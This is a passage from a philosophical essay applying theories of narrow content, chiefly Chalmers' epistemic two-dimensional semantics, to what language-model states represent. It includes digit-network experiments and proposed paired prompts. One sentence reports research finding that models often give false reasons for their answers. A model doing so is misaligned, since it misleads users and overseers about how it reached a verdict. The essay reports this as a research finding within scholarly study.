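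Max Newman, a mathematician, showed in 1928 how little this requires. He was criticizing Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Take any four coins and number them from 1 to 4 however you like. Pair the "Oslo" state with coin 1, "Paris" with coin 2, and so on. The order of the states now matches the order of the coins. The same trick works with any relation $R$ and any pairing $f$ of states with things, because we can always define a matching relation among the things:

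$$R' = \{(f(x), f(y)) : x \text{ bears } R \text{ to } y\}.$$

If all we know is that some relation among the things matches the network's structure, we know only that there are enough things.

Putnam's 1981 permutation argument keeps the same objects but changes which words refer to them. In the table, each name shifts to the next city, and the meaning of "is north of" changes so that every sentence keeps its truth value.

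| Words | Usual interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Oslo" | Oslo | Paris |
| "Paris" | Paris | Rome |
| "Rome" | Rome | Cairo |
| "Cairo" | Cairo | Oslo |
| "is north of" | is earlier in the order Oslo, Paris, Rome, Cairo | is earlier in the order Paris, Rome, Cairo, Oslo |

On the shifted interpretation, "Oslo is north of Rome" is about Paris and Cairo, and it is still true because Paris comes before Cairo in the new order. "Cairo is north of Oslo" is about Oslo and Paris, and it is still false because Oslo now comes last. Every sentence built from these words keeps its truth value, so every valid inference stays valid. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model would plausibly learn the same weights from a community whose language had the syntax of English but a wildly different interpretation.

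Most of us would insist that our own word "Oslo" refers to Oslo. *Structure and Categoricity* (2015) attributes to Charles Parsons the view that we can settle what our own words refer to only by "acquiescence in our mother tongue". That doesn't help someone interpreting a network from outside, because its activations aren't words in the interpreter's language.

### Reading digits from scrambled weights

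Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, reports experiments that seem to point the other way. He starts from the idea that if experience depends only on the brain, a brain state can't be open to several interpretations in the way that one string of bits can be read as a picture or as music. He measures ambiguity as a conditional entropy,

$$\text{ambiguity} = H(I \mid R),$$

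where $I$ stands for the possible interpretations and $R$ for the representation. This is the average amount of information, in bits, that we still need to find the right interpretation once we have the representation. If all ten digits are equally likely, the ambiguity is about 3.3 bits. If only two remain, it is 1 bit, and if only one remains, it is zero.

Lässig built 3,000 small networks for recognizing handwritten digits. Each had 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image), two hidden layers of 50 units each, and ten output units (one per digit). A thousand networks kept their random initial weights, a thousand were trained by the standard method, and a thousand were trained with dropout, which randomly switched off 20% of the hidden units during training. He then scrambled the order of the output units and tried to work out from the weights alone which digit each one stood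 for.

Each output unit has 50 incoming weights. Lässig computed how similar every pair of units was by taking the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights, which gave a ten-by-ten table of similarities, $G$. He averaged the tables of five networks whose digits he knew to make a reference table. For each of ten test networks, he then tried all 3,628,800 orders of the output units and chose the one whose table was closest to the reference:

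$$\hat{\sigma} = \arg\min_{\sigma} \left\| G_{\text{ref}} - P_\sigma G_{\text{test}} P_\sigma^{T} \right\|_F.$$

Here $P_\sigma$ puts the units in the order $\sigma$. The double bars denote the distance between the tables, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

Suppose, for example, that the reference similarities between three digits are 0.6 for 4 and 9, 0.2 for 9 and 1, and 0.1 for 4 and 1. In a scrambled network, units A and B have a similarity of 0.58, A and C 0.21, and B and C 0.09. The best match assigns A to 9, B to 4 and C to 1. With two units, there is only one similarity, and it stays the same when we swap them. So Lässig's method got two-unit cases right 50% of the time, which is chance. Its advantage over chance grew as he added units.

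He also trained a separate decoder network on 800 networks and tested it on another 200. He used the same kind of decoder to try to recover how far each scrambled input's pixel was from the center of the image. The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in distance that the decoder accounted for ($R^2$).

| Training | Digits, by matching | Digits, by decoder | Distance from center ($R^2$) |
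|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 10% | about 0 |
| Standard | 38% | 25% | 0.844 |
| Dropout | 100% | 75% | 0.695 |

Chance accuracy for the digits was 10%. Networks trained by the two methods recognized digits almost equally well, so good performance didn't guarantee an unambiguous structure. Lässig suggests that dropout makes units for similar digits share features, but he doesn't know why it had the opposite effect on the inputs. Distance from the center also doesn't fully specify a pixel's position, since pixels on the left and right edges can be equally far out. The decoder did much worse on both tasks when it was given only a unit's own similarities to the others, without the rest of the table. Matching also worked well between networks with different hidden layers, so networks trained separately on these digits have similar structures.

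The 100% result means that the ambiguity was zero relative to what Lässig already knew. He knew that the units stood for the ten digits, and he had labels for the reference networks. If he had relabeled all the reference units, calling the unit for zero "one", the unit for one "two", and so on, matching would have recovered the new labels just as well. Matching finds which units in one network correspond to which units in another. The labels come from knowing which images made the reference units respond.

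A Twin Earth case supports the same point. If a community writes the number four with the shape 7, its images and its networks' weights could still be identical to ours. Lässig's method would then label the unit "seven", although the shape means four in that community.

Lässig acknowledges that he measured ambiguity given a context, but he thinks this limitation is practical. A decoder could tell whether a network had learned digits or pictures of clothing, with 99.8% accuracy for dropout networks and 84.3% for standard ones, and he suggests that a decoder trained on many kinds of networks might work out the context itself. But choosing between two known sets of images is very different from choosing among all possible subjects, and any such decoder would get its labels from people who knew what the networks were trained on. Lässig also replies that his decoders discover a structure that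 is really in the weights. That is true, and it makes the structure good evidence of what a unit represents, but it doesn't follow that the structure makes the unit represent it, just as a rash can be good evidence of measles without making the illness measles.

### Natural relations and causes

Newman's coins match the network only because of an arbitrary numbering. Lewis replied to Putnam in 1984 that a correct interpretation has to favor natural properties and relations, which mark real similarities among things. Being north of something is more natural than the shifted order that puts Oslo last. If "is north of" must have its usual meaning, only one assignment of the names to the four cities fits.

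This also explains what Lässig's method achieves. Once we know that similarities among units reflect similarities among digits, only one assignment of digits to units fits, provided the pattern of similarities is uneven enough. Some structures remain ambiguous even when we know what their relations represent. If a network recorded only which cities lie between which others, we could swap north and south without changing any of the recorded relations.

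An internalist can accept Lewis's answer if the same relations are natural wherever the thinker is, since duplicates would then get the same interpretation. We would have to choose the best interpretation from all possible things, not just those around the network. However, several natural structures may fit. Williams discusses work by Abdou and colleagues, who found that the activations for color words in three language models partly matched the similarities among colors. But how people use color words also reflects those similarities, so the activations may correspond to facts about words. Both structures seem natural enough, and we can't tell from Lewis's answer which one the states are about.

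Another reply is that only relations with the right causes and effects count. Drawing on Nicholas Shea, Williams separates two requirements, the first of which is that the system's processing must respond to the internal relation. Neurons may differ slightly in hue, and those differences may happen to match something outside, but they fail this test because nothing in the brain responds to hue. Relations between activation vectors can pass it. Merullo and colleagues found that adding one vector made a model more likely to answer "Warsaw" instead of "Poland", or "Beijing" instead of "China", though it had no effect in 37% of cases.

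Lässig's similarities haven't passed this test, because the output units are in the last layer and no later part of the network compares their weights. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) similarly argues that the brain may be unable to use the neural structure that best matches an experience.

Duplicates process their states the same way, so this first requirement is internal. But it restricts only the relations inside the network, which match Newman's coins as well as they match the cities. Williams therefore also requires that the match with the outside structure help explain why the system succeeds at its tasks. Distances in a frog's neural activity might happen to match distances among asteroids, but that wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies.

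What counts as success then depends on the task. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people knew. A model that kept answering "Warsaw" would fail at naming the capital but succeed at predicting what people write. Williams uses training history to decide which task a model has. Training on text rewards likely words, while training on human ratings can also reward true answers. He proposes a test of which structure a model trained on human ratings relies on. The test shifts the model's activations either toward the true capitals or toward the cities that texts most often mention with each country, such as Sydney with Australia, and compares how much each shift improves its answers.

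This is a sensible way to investigate real models, but it isn't internalist, because networks with the same weights could have different training histories.

Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, suggests a way to fix what states mean without appealing to anything outside the system. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026) applies Newman's objection to the idea that an experience of red is defined by its relations to other experiences. The theory's answer is that each experience also has its own internal structure. But if a network has no experience, looking inside one of its states would only reveal more relations among numbers, and we can match those with coins too.

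An internalist might instead appeal to the network's present dispositions rather than its training history, such as a tendency to withdraw "Warsaw" when someone mentions the move. Block reports a similar proposal about addition, that a person's willingness to correct an answer shows which function they mean. Critics reply that two people could be willing to make exactly the same corrections and still mean different functions. The permutation argument raises the same difficulty for the network, because an interpretation that reassigns "Warsaw" and "Kraków" can also reassign the words in the correction.

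## Chalmers' epistemic two-dimensional semantics

Relations among a system's states seem to fit too many things to determine what the states represent. Chalmers starts instead from what a thinker ought to conclude when given information about the world. Suppose someone tells Oscar everything about how the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves and what it is made of. If the liquid is H2O, he should conclude that water is H2O, and if it is XYZ, he should conclude that water is XYZ. He needs no further experiment in either case.

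Chalmers holds that an ideal reasoner could work out all truths from a limited class of basic ones, a thesis he calls scrutability. He and Frank Jackson argued in 2001 that the basic truths could be those about microphysics, conscious experience and the thinker's own location, plus a statement that nothing has been left out. His theory of content needs some limited vocabulary that can express enough truths to work out the rest, but it doesn't have to be the vocabulary of that list.

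### Epistemic possibilities and scenarios

A thought is a priori, like "2 + 2 = 4", if reasoning could justify it conclusively without help from experience. A thought is epistemically possible, in Chalmers' sense, if reasoning alone can't rule it out. "Water is XYZ" is epistemically possible even for a chemist who knows that it is false, because she learned this from experiments. The reasoning may be too long for anyone to carry out, so the theory depends on an idealization.

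"Water is XYZ" leaves almost everything else about the world open. If we fill in every detail, we get a scenario, a complete way the world might be that can't be ruled out a priori. Chalmers usually represents scenarios by possible worlds, but there may be too few of them. If a god exists in every possible world but no reasoning could prove it, then no possible world matches the epistemic possibility that there is no god. Chalmers doubts that there are such necessities, but another version of his theory allows for them by building scenarios from consistent sets of sentences.

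### One world considered in two ways

Gareth Evans introduced "Julius" as a name for whoever invented the zip. If it turns out that the outlaw Ned Kelly invented the zip, Kelly is Julius. But if Kelly *had* invented the zip, he would not have been Julius, because Julius is the man who actually invented it. In the first case we consider a world as actual, as a way our world may be. In the second we keep the facts about our world fixed and consider the other world as counterfactual, as a way things might have been.

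Each way of considering worlds gives a thought its own function from worlds to truth values. Let D be a complete description of a scenario W, and let the sentence S express the thought T. W verifies T when the conditional "if D, then S" is a priori, and it falsifies T when "if D, then not S" is a priori. The epistemic intension of T records these verdicts:

$$E_T(W)=\begin{cases}\text{true} & \text{if } D\supset S \text{ is a priori},\\ \text{false} & \text{if } D\supset \neg S \text{ is a priori}.\end{cases}$$

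A conditional written with ⊃ is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. For a vague thought, such as that Oscar is tall, it may be that neither conditional is a priori, and the intension then has no definite value at W. The secondary intension of T is true at W if S would have been the case had D been the case.

To see how the two differ, we can again treat Earth and Twin Earth as two ways one planet might be. Suppose Oscar and his twin understand the chemical formulas but don't know which liquid fills their lakes. In the table, we also assume that Kripke and Putnam are right about "water", so when Oscar talks about what might have been, his word still refers to H2O.

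| Thinker | Thought | Epistemic: Earth | Epistemic: Twin Earth | Secondary: Earth | Secondary: Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscar | Water is H2O | true | false | true | true |
| Oscar | The lakes contain water | true | true | true | false |
| Twin | Water is H2O | true | false | false | false |
| Twin | The lakes contain water | true | true | false | true |

If Oscar found out that the lakes were full of XYZ, he would conclude that water was XYZ, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, not that the lakes contained no water. The epistemic intension of "the lakes contain water" is therefore true at Twin Earth. But if the lakes *had* contained XYZ, they would have contained something that only resembled water, so the secondary intension is false there. The two men's epistemic intensions match in every column, but their secondary intensions differ.

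Oscar's first row also shows how a truth can be necessary even though people can discover it only by experiment. "Water is H2O" has a secondary intension that is true in all worlds and an epistemic intension that is false in some. "Julius invented the zip" is the reverse, because we know it without investigation but someone else might have invented the zip. The two intensions always agree at the thinker's own world, so no thought is both true and false.

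Concepts have epistemic intensions too. To find the one for "water", we ask what water is if scenario W is actual. The answer is roughly the main clear, drinkable liquid in the oceans and lakes, but there need not be a description that gives the right answer for every scenario. Kripke imagined that a man called Gödel had stolen his famous theorem from a man called Schmidt. If we discovered this, we would conclude that Gödel was a thief, not that "Gödel" had referred to Schmidt all along. The epistemic intension of "Gödel" therefore doesn't always pick out whoever proved the theorem.

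Descriptions failed as narrow contents because words like "liquid" and "lake" may themselves be broad. Chalmers has an answer to this problem because he identifies the content with the function, and a description only indicates roughly which function it is. But he still needs words to describe the scenarios, so part of the problem remains.

### What the description of a scenario must leave out

In *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, Chalmers allows only some words in D. Without this restriction, D could include Kripke's description of Twin Earth as a counterfactual world, in which water is H2O and the lakes contain none. Anyone who accepted that D would have to conclude that the lakes contained no water, and the epistemic intension would match the secondary one. Also, if D contained "water", Oscar and his twin would be considering different hypotheses when they ran through the same words, even though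 they are duplicates.

D must therefore use semantically neutral terms, which are roughly those that no Twin Earth case can affect. According to Chalmers in *Twenty-First Excursus*, a term is open to such cases if, when a speaker uses it without deferring to other people about its reference, a twin's matching use could refer to something else. "Water" is open to them, but "zero" is not. Chalmers excludes deference because otherwise almost any word would be open to Twin Earth cases. A community could use "zero" for another number, and a speaker who deferred to that community would then refer to that number too.

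Chalmers' examples of words that seem neutral (not open to Twin Earth cases) include "friend", "action", "cause", "conscious", "two" and "and". He thinks anyone who claims that all words are open to Twin Earth cases needs a new argument, because Putnam's covers mainly names and natural kind terms, and Burge's depends on deference. If "hydrogen" is not neutral, D can instead include the claim that there is a kind of thing with certain causal relations to other kinds and to what people observe. Critics doubt that there are enough neutral terms to describe a whole world.

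If one world contains both planets, Oscar could know a complete neutral description of it and still not know whether water is H2O, because he wouldn't know which planet he was on. A scenario therefore has a marked individual and a marked time, like the "you are here" arrow on a map. "I am a philosopher" is true at a scenario if the marked individual is a philosopher.

The marked individual also helps explain action. In an example from Kaplan, a man's pants catch fire while someone else watches. Both believe that the man's pants are on fire, and their beliefs have the same secondary intension, but only the man has a reason to jump into a river. Their epistemic intensions differ because the man's belief is about the marked individual, while the onlooker's is about someone the marked individual can see.

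If a language model's passing states belong to the virtual instance, that instance would be the marked individual. When the two shops' copies of one model receive the same message about order 12, the resulting states could share an epistemic intension, which concerns order 12 at the shop this conversation belongs to. Their secondary intensions concern two different orders.

### Scenarios that don't contain the thought

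In simple cases about water, an epistemic intension gives the same results as Stalnaker's diagonal proposition. But the diagonal depends on what the thought means in each world, while Chalmers evaluates the thinker's actual thought on the hypothesis that the world is actual. The scenario therefore need not contain the thought. For example, the epistemic intension of "1 + 1 = 2" is true at every scenario, but its diagonal is false in a world where people use "1" to mean three and "2" to mean seven.

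Block and Stalnaker's problem of what to hold constant doesn't arise either, because we consider only the network we are studying, not others that share a vector with it. We also don't need to know its broad content first, since the epistemic intension and the facts about the actual world together determine the secondary intension.

The account is also less holistic than White's. Learning a fact usually changes a person's opinion about which scenario is actual, but not what the person should conclude if a given scenario is actual. Block's twins, who learn different meanings of "grug", can therefore keep the epistemic intension they shared. Further training on news about one lake also need not change what a model's "water" states represent.

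Chalmers relies on a relation of justification between hypotheses and thoughts instead of a theory of broad content, and he has no account of that relation in physical terms. He thinks a thinker's functional organization and conscious experience together determine epistemic content. If so, a model's weights may not be enough to determine it. In *Reply to Schiffer's "Mental Content and Epistemic Two-Dimensional Semantics"*, he also accepts that a creature whose states are not subject to standards of good reasoning may have no epistemic contents.

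### Why duplicates should agree

Suppose Oscar and his twin each think "there is water in my pool", and consider a scenario where XYZ fills the oceans and lakes and only the pool contains H2O. Oscar should conclude that if this scenario is actual, his thought is false, even though the pool contains the liquid he has in fact been calling "water". His twin should conclude the same, and so should a brain in a vat that matches theirs, since it can reason about the same hypothesis in the same way.

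Chalmers generalizes from such cases in two steps. If reasoning alone can justify one person's thought, it can also justify the matching thought in a duplicate. And when one of them considers the hypothesis that W is actual, the other considers the same hypothesis, because the terms in D are neutral. "If D, then S" is therefore a priori for both or for neither, and they share an epistemic intension. The first step is plausible, but an externalist who thinks surroundings can affect what a person has reason to believe need not accept it. The second step depends on the vocabulary of D being neutral.

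The argument also depends on what we count as a duplicate. Justin Fisher imagined creatures whose brains work normally only if cosmic rays hit them every hundredth of a second. For a moment, one of them could have a brain in the same physical state as an ordinary creature's, even though one was driving a car and the other was playing the saxophone. Chalmers concedes that the two would have different thoughts, so he requires duplicates to share their dispositions to go from one internal state to the next, as well as their present state. By this standard, two machines that store the same weights are not duplicates if their software uses the weights in different calculations.

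When a thinker defers to others about what a word means, the epistemic intension of his concept depends on the word itself. Burge's patient should accept that arthritis can occur in the thigh if he learns that doctors around him use the word that way, and reject it if he learns that they don't. His duplicate in the other community should respond to the same information in the same way. For both men, the concept picks out whatever "arthritis" refers to in the marked individual's community. "Elm" and "beech" work similarly for Putnam, so his two concepts have different epistemic intensions even though he can't tell the trees apart. The drawback is that these thoughts have no truth value at scenarios where nobody uses the word, although the thoughts themselves need not occur there.

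Much of a text-only model's vocabulary may be deferential in this way. Chalmers describes "water" as picking out roughly a liquid the marked individual is acquainted with, and a model that has received only text isn't acquainted with any liquid. Its "water" states more plausibly concern whatever the writers of its training text called "water". But the tokenizer's table determines which word a token number stands for, so unless the table counts as part of the system, the weights could fix at most a content like "whatever people call by the word that reaches me as number 417".

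Thoughts such as "that is pretty" raise another complication. Here "that" picks out, roughly, the cause of a certain experience, but someone who sees two identical red spots in symmetrical positions may have no description that fits only one of them. Chalmers suggests that a scenario may then need a marked experience as well as a marked person and time. (Mirror Man, a perfectly symmetrical thinker, is a harder case.) For a model without experiences, a marked position in the text might serve the same purpose.

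### Testing a model with paired prompts

Chalmers recommends two kinds of question for finding out what one's own thoughts represent, and a researcher could put both to a language model:

1. If the liquid in the lakes turns out to be XYZ, is water XYZ?
2. If the lakes had contained XYZ, would that have been water?

The first prompt tests the epistemic intension and the second tests the secondary intension. The first should add that the liquid has always been XYZ, so that the model doesn't answer as if it had changed recently. The second should state that the lakes in fact contain H2O. Neither prompt describes a complete scenario, but Chalmers allows partial descriptions when they contain enough to settle the question.

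| First answer | Second answer | How the model seems to use "water" |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | For whatever the lakes really contain, and for that same liquid when discussing what might have been |
| yes | yes | As a description, such as "the liquid in the lakes" |
| no | no | As another word for H2O |
| no | yes | Unclear; it may have misread a prompt |

A model might give the first pattern only because it answers "yes" to any question with "turns out" and "no" to any question with "had". To check, the researcher can replace "water" with "H2O", which should get "no" both times, and then with "the liquid in the lakes", which should get "yes" both times. If all three expressions get the same pair of answers, the model is responding to the grammar.

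A model's training data probably also included discussions of Twin Earth, and "XYZ" would reveal the source. The researcher could instead invent a substance and explain its name in the prompt, but this would test what an instance can do with a newly introduced concept. An ordinary word that philosophers seldom discuss, such as "chalk", paired with an unfamiliar formula, would be a better test of standing states in the weights. The pool case is also useful here, because a model that only associates "water" with "H2O" would answer that the pool contains water.

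These prompts don't answer the permutation argument, because an interpretation could reassign "lakes" and "liquid" along with "water". But if we grant that the other words have their usual meanings, the prompts can show how "water" depends on them.

With that granted, a further prompt could show whether the model's use of "water" is deferential. The researcher would ask what water is if it turns out that XYZ fills the lakes but everyone has always used "water" only for a different liquid, found in deep wells. A model that answers "XYZ" is identifying water as the liquid in the lakes, while one that answers "the liquid in the wells" is deferring to how other people use the word.

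## Ideal reflection and systems that cannot reflect ideally

The prompts about lakes and wells elicit a model's quick verdicts on short descriptions. An epistemic intension consists of verdicts on complete descriptions of worlds, which no real thinker could take in. Chalmers (2012) argues in *Constructing the World* that such verdicts exist even though nobody can reach them all.

Chalmers starts from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect that knew the laws of nature and the position of everything in the universe, and could work out the rest. Chalmers thinks this intellect needs more information. Quantum mechanics suggests that the present doesn't determine the future. Physics may not reveal what seeing red is like to someone who has never seen colors, and a complete map of the universe leaves out that today is Tuesday. An intellect inside the world also leads to a paradox, because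 it could predict its own actions and then do something else. Chalmers avoids this by having it reason about the world from outside, in the form "if these truths hold, then so does this one". His scrutability thesis is that there is a limited class of truths, C, such that for every truth *p* an ideal reasoner could know "if C, then *p*" a priori.

Chalmers's main candidate for C is a list that he and Jackson proposed, which he calls PQTI. It contains truths about physics (P), truths about conscious experience (Q), truths about who the thinker is and what time it is (I, for "indexical"), and a "that's all" clause (T). Without T, the reasoner couldn't conclude that there are no ghosts, since the list might have left them out. T is the claim that all positive truths follow from the rest of the list. A positive truth is one that adding more things to the world couldn't make false. Chalmers excludes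 tricks such as coding every truth into a single number, and he wants the vocabulary of C to come from a few families of terms, ideally fewer than ten.

PQTI describes only the actual world. Epistemic intensions require the more general thesis that a limited vocabulary is enough to settle whether each thought is true in each scenario, apart from vague cases.

### What an ideal reasoner has that we lack

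The reasoner needs enough memory for the whole description and unlimited time, and must make no mistakes. Chalmers's imagined "Cosmoscope" would help with memory. *Glossary (for Constructing the World)* describes it as a virtual-reality machine that conveys the physical, experiential and indexical information. Its user would still have to reason correctly for as long as the question took.

Even a perfect reasoner may have grounds to doubt its conclusions if the description it reasons from includes its own unreliability. *Insulated Idealization and the Problem of Self-Doubt* (2012), part of the same book, considers someone who is unreliable at mathematics. An ideal version of him could prove a theorem without error, but if he also supposes that he is unreliable, he should apparently doubt his proof. The book therefore defines scrutability using an "insulated" degree of belief, which excludes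 such self-doubt. A realistic scenario for a language model would include its record of arithmetical errors, so we would have to correct its arithmetic and also stop it from doubting the results because of that record.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is unclear how this applies to animals. A dog that sees its owner pick up the lead seems to expect a walk, but it can't consider the hypothesis that a scenario is actual. We could imagine improving the dog's memory and reasoning until it could. But there are many ways to do this, and they might produce dogs with different concepts of a walk.

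Daniel Dennett's approach to narrow content doesn't require reflection. He proposed in 1982 that we look for the worlds to which a creature is ideally suited, roughly those where its attempts to get what it wants would succeed. We can apply this to cats and dogs, but it seems to attribute too much. A baby that jerks its hand away from something hot is better suited to worlds where heat damages bodies, but it needn't believe that heat is damaging. The approach also gives a creature's total view of the world without assigning parts of that view to particular states, so we couldn't use it to work out what one activation in a network represents.

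### What gives a state its intension

The definition of an epistemic intension starts with a thought and a sentence S that expresses it. With a network, we start with only an activation. Before we can ask whether "if D, then S" is a priori, something has to make the activation express S rather than some other sentence.

Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of theory. One specifies what a sign means, for example that "+" means addition. The other explains why it has that meaning, for example because of how people use it. Epistemic two-dimensional semantics is a theory of the first kind. It specifies what sort of thing a thought's content is, and it is compatible with many accounts of how the thought came to have that content.

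Chalmers (2021), in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, sketches an account of the second kind. To explain how a thought gets its intension, he looks to the inferences that thinkers are actually disposed to make. Appealing to the inferences they ideally ought to make would be circular, because what we ought to infer from a thought seems to depend on what the thought means.

These inferences can be much simpler than verdicts on whole worlds. Suppose someone reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and justified, but most philosophers deny that it is knowledge. We may be disposed to infer provisionally that a true and justified belief is knowledge, and to withdraw the conclusion if we hear that the belief was true by luck. We may also be firmly disposed never to count a false belief as knowledge. Chalmers proposes to choose the intension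 that makes the firm inferences preserve truth in every scenario and the provisional ones in as many as possible. A few simple dispositions could then settle many scenarios that the thinker has never considered.

On its own, this would face the permutation argument, since we could reinterpret all the concepts at once. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents? (2026)* raises a related problem for the log of an AI system's beliefs that Chalmers wants researchers to build. If incompatible sets of beliefs and goals make equally good sense of what a system does, the log will depend on the interpreter's choices, and requiring the system to be ideally rational may not remove the ambiguity.

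Chalmers answers by dividing concepts into two tiers. Inferences connect concepts in the second tier to those in the first, which get their content in some other way. He thinks perceptual concepts may get their content from acquaintance, a direct awareness of things such as colors, and he doubts that we can explain this awareness in physical terms. Logical and mathematical concepts may get theirs from acquaintance too, or from distinctive patterns of inference.

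A model that receives only text may not be acquainted with anything. Its first tier would then contain at most logical and mathematical concepts, which brings back Newman's problem of too many matching structures. Chalmers suggests elsewhere that language models arguably inherit meanings from the language they use, but their content would then depend on other speakers.

Chalmers's account also has to pick out the inferences that matter without relying on what they mean, so that "bachelors are unmarried" counts but "bachelors are untidy" doesn't. He considers counting inferences that a thinker finds compelling without relying on any other premise, or those the thinker would never give up. But a model's acceptance of "Paris is the capital of France" may be just as hard to change, and that sentence isn't a priori. Chalmers regards the problem of picking out the right inferences as the most serious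 objection to his proposal, and he isn't confident that the proposal can succeed.

He seeks only a sufficient condition for mastering a concept, so a child who has the concept without the required dispositions isn't a counterexample. That is reasonable for a first theory, but it doesn't explain what gives the child's thought its content, and it may not explain the content of many of a network's states either.

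### A network that adds up to 999

Kripke's example of the person who gives 5 as the sum of two much larger numbers showed that we can't tell what someone means from their answers unless we know which ones are mistakes. A small network has the same problem. It adds numbers column by column, starting with the units. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the digits in column $i$, and let $c_i$ be the carry from the column before, with $c_0=0$. For the units, tens and hundreds ($i=0,1,2$), the network computes

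$$s_i=a_i+b_i+c_i,\qquad c_{i+1}=\max(0,s_i-9)-\max(0,s_i-10),\qquad d_i=s_i-10c_{i+1}.$$

The carry is 1 if the column's total is at least 10, and 0 otherwise. The digits of the answer are $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$, with the last carry, $c_3$, in the thousands place. The network also has inputs for thousands digits, but the weights on them started at zero and stayed there because no training example had a fourth digit.

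Define "clipped addition" as dropping everything above the hundreds from both numbers and then adding what remains.

| Problem | Network's answer | Addition | Clipped addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 278 + 145 | 423 | 423 | 423 |
| 700 + 600 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 1,204 + 1,311 | 515 | 2,515 | 515 |

We can idealize this network in two ways. If it is adding, it has too few columns, and with enough of them it would answer 2,515. If it is doing clipped addition, it already has all the columns it needs, and 515 is correct. The choice affects the network's epistemic intensions. If its answer of 515 counts as a judgment about the two numbers, that judgment is false in every scenario on the first reading and true in every scenario on the second.

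Appealing to a perfect reasoner doesn't help, because someone who reasons perfectly about clipped addition will also answer 515. We could remove the network's errors only if we already knew which answers were errors.

One reply is that addition is simpler. In *Twentieth Excursus*, Chalmers calls Kripke's argument perhaps the biggest challenge to accounts based on inference, and suggests that a concept may stand for addition partly because addition is natural. He allows naturalness to decide only where a thinker has no disposition to answer or has an irrational one. If it could overrule careful judgment, he points out, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle and nearly all of us would be wrong about its borders. But the network does have a disposition at 1,204, where it reliably answers 515. Naturalness could overrule that answer only if the answer were irrational, and it is irrational only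 if the network means addition. A person who gave the same answer might check it by counting and take it back, which would show that the first answer wasn't a considered one, but this network has no way to check.

A better reply appeals to how the network computes its answers. The network applies one rule to three columns, and the obvious way to continue is to apply the same rule to a fourth. A network that had memorized the answers to all one million pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 would contain no such rule. This reply suits an internalist, since duplicates share their circuits, and it rules out strange functions that make an exception for a single pair of numbers. It works less well against clipped addition, which uses the same rule but stops after the hundreds. The zeros in the weights could be a gap in an adding machine or part of a machine for clipped addition, and the circuit is the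 same either way.

Chalmers can't say that the network means addition because its makers trained it to add. The training examples alone don't favor addition, since none had a fourth digit and clipped addition would have scored perfectly on all of them. The explanation therefore has to rely on what the engineers intended. On this explanation, if other engineers had wanted clipped addition and trained an identical network on the same examples, the two networks would mean different things. The engineers' intention is a good reason to call the first network faulty, but it is part of the network's history. On the form of internalism Chalmers recommends, a history that makes no difference to a system's present dispositions makes no difference to its mental states.

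His own reply is that addition can be defined from the idea of a successor, the next whole number. Writing $S(y)$ for the successor of $y$, the definition is

$$x+0=x,\qquad x+S(y)=S(x+y).$$

Anyone who accepts these equations for all numbers can't mean clipped addition, which gives 204 for 1,204 + 0. Chalmers puts successor in the first tier, where its content already covers infinitely many numbers. Nothing in the small network connects its answers to successors, so the reply doesn't apply to it. A language model can state and use the equations, so the case that it means addition is stronger. However, it has also used "successor" only finitely often, so the rule-following problem becomes a problem about the first tier, where something has to make that word stand for the next number in every case.

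Chalmers extends perceptual concepts in a similar way in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*. J. R. G. Williams worries that perception and action concern only a thinker's immediate surroundings, so we could reinterpret thoughts about everything farther away. Chalmers answers that someone who can see that two things are a meter apart can link such distances together and think about an object 200 meters away. This works if the concept of a meter means the same inside and outside the range of perception. The corresponding assumption for the small network, that the rule for columns continues past the hundreds, is in dispute.

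### When a model changes its mind

The small network gives the same answer every time, but a language model may change its verdict about a scenario when someone rewords the question. Chalmers compares this to what Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", where a person has no definite belief but perhaps has beliefs relative to a context. A stable wrong answer suggests a false belief instead.

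An epistemic intension must assign one verdict to each scenario, unless there is a principled reason why there is none. If a model classifies XYZ as water in seven runs out of ten, we shouldn't conclude that "water" is seven-tenths true of XYZ. When the runs differ only in random sampling, we can look at the probabilities before a token is sampled. This is harder if the model reasons at length before answering, because each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next, and two runs may produce different arguments.

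More reasoning may not make the verdicts converge in the way ideal reflection is supposed to. In 2025 experiments on rounding errors by Yuan and colleagues, a small model reasoned for thousands of tokens about mathematics problems with definite answers, but didn't reliably reach the same answers on different hardware, even without random sampling. Tiny differences in the arithmetic had changed a token somewhere, and the reasoning diverged from that point.

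The experiments didn't compare short and long reasoning on the same problems, so longer reasoning may still increase agreement on average. A direct test would give a model the same scenario in several wordings, let it reason for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, and measure how often the verdicts agreed at each length. Agreement would not show that the verdicts were correct, since the small network would always give the same verdict on 515. The written reasoning also might not explain why the model reached its verdicts. Chalmers cites 2023 work by Miles Turpin and colleagues suggesting that models often give false reasons for their answers.

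Human judgments can also be more stable than a single answer suggests, and the same may be true of models. In the 2026 tests on names in Devanagari, for example, Qwen's scores separated true pairs from false ones far better than its answers did. Anyone who wants the model's considered verdict would have to choose between the answers and the scores, and justify that choice.

### One model, many characters

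A model can also write as different people. If we ask it to write as a modern chemist, it may deny that a lake of XYZ would have been a lake of water. If we ask it to write as an apothecary of 1750, it may call any clear, drinkable liquid "water". The weights are the same in both cases, but the two sets of verdicts would give "water" different intensions.

If the subject is the virtual instance, this isn't a contradiction, because the two instances have different transcripts and so aren't duplicates. The weights could still determine which intension goes with which transcript. But a single transcript may contain a conversation between the chemist and the apothecary. After a novelist writes such a scene, we can find out what she thinks by asking her. If we ask a model, the answer may come from another character, the helpful assistant that developers trained it to play. When Beckmann and Butlin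 edited Qwen's cache in 2026, even the model's account of its identity changed.

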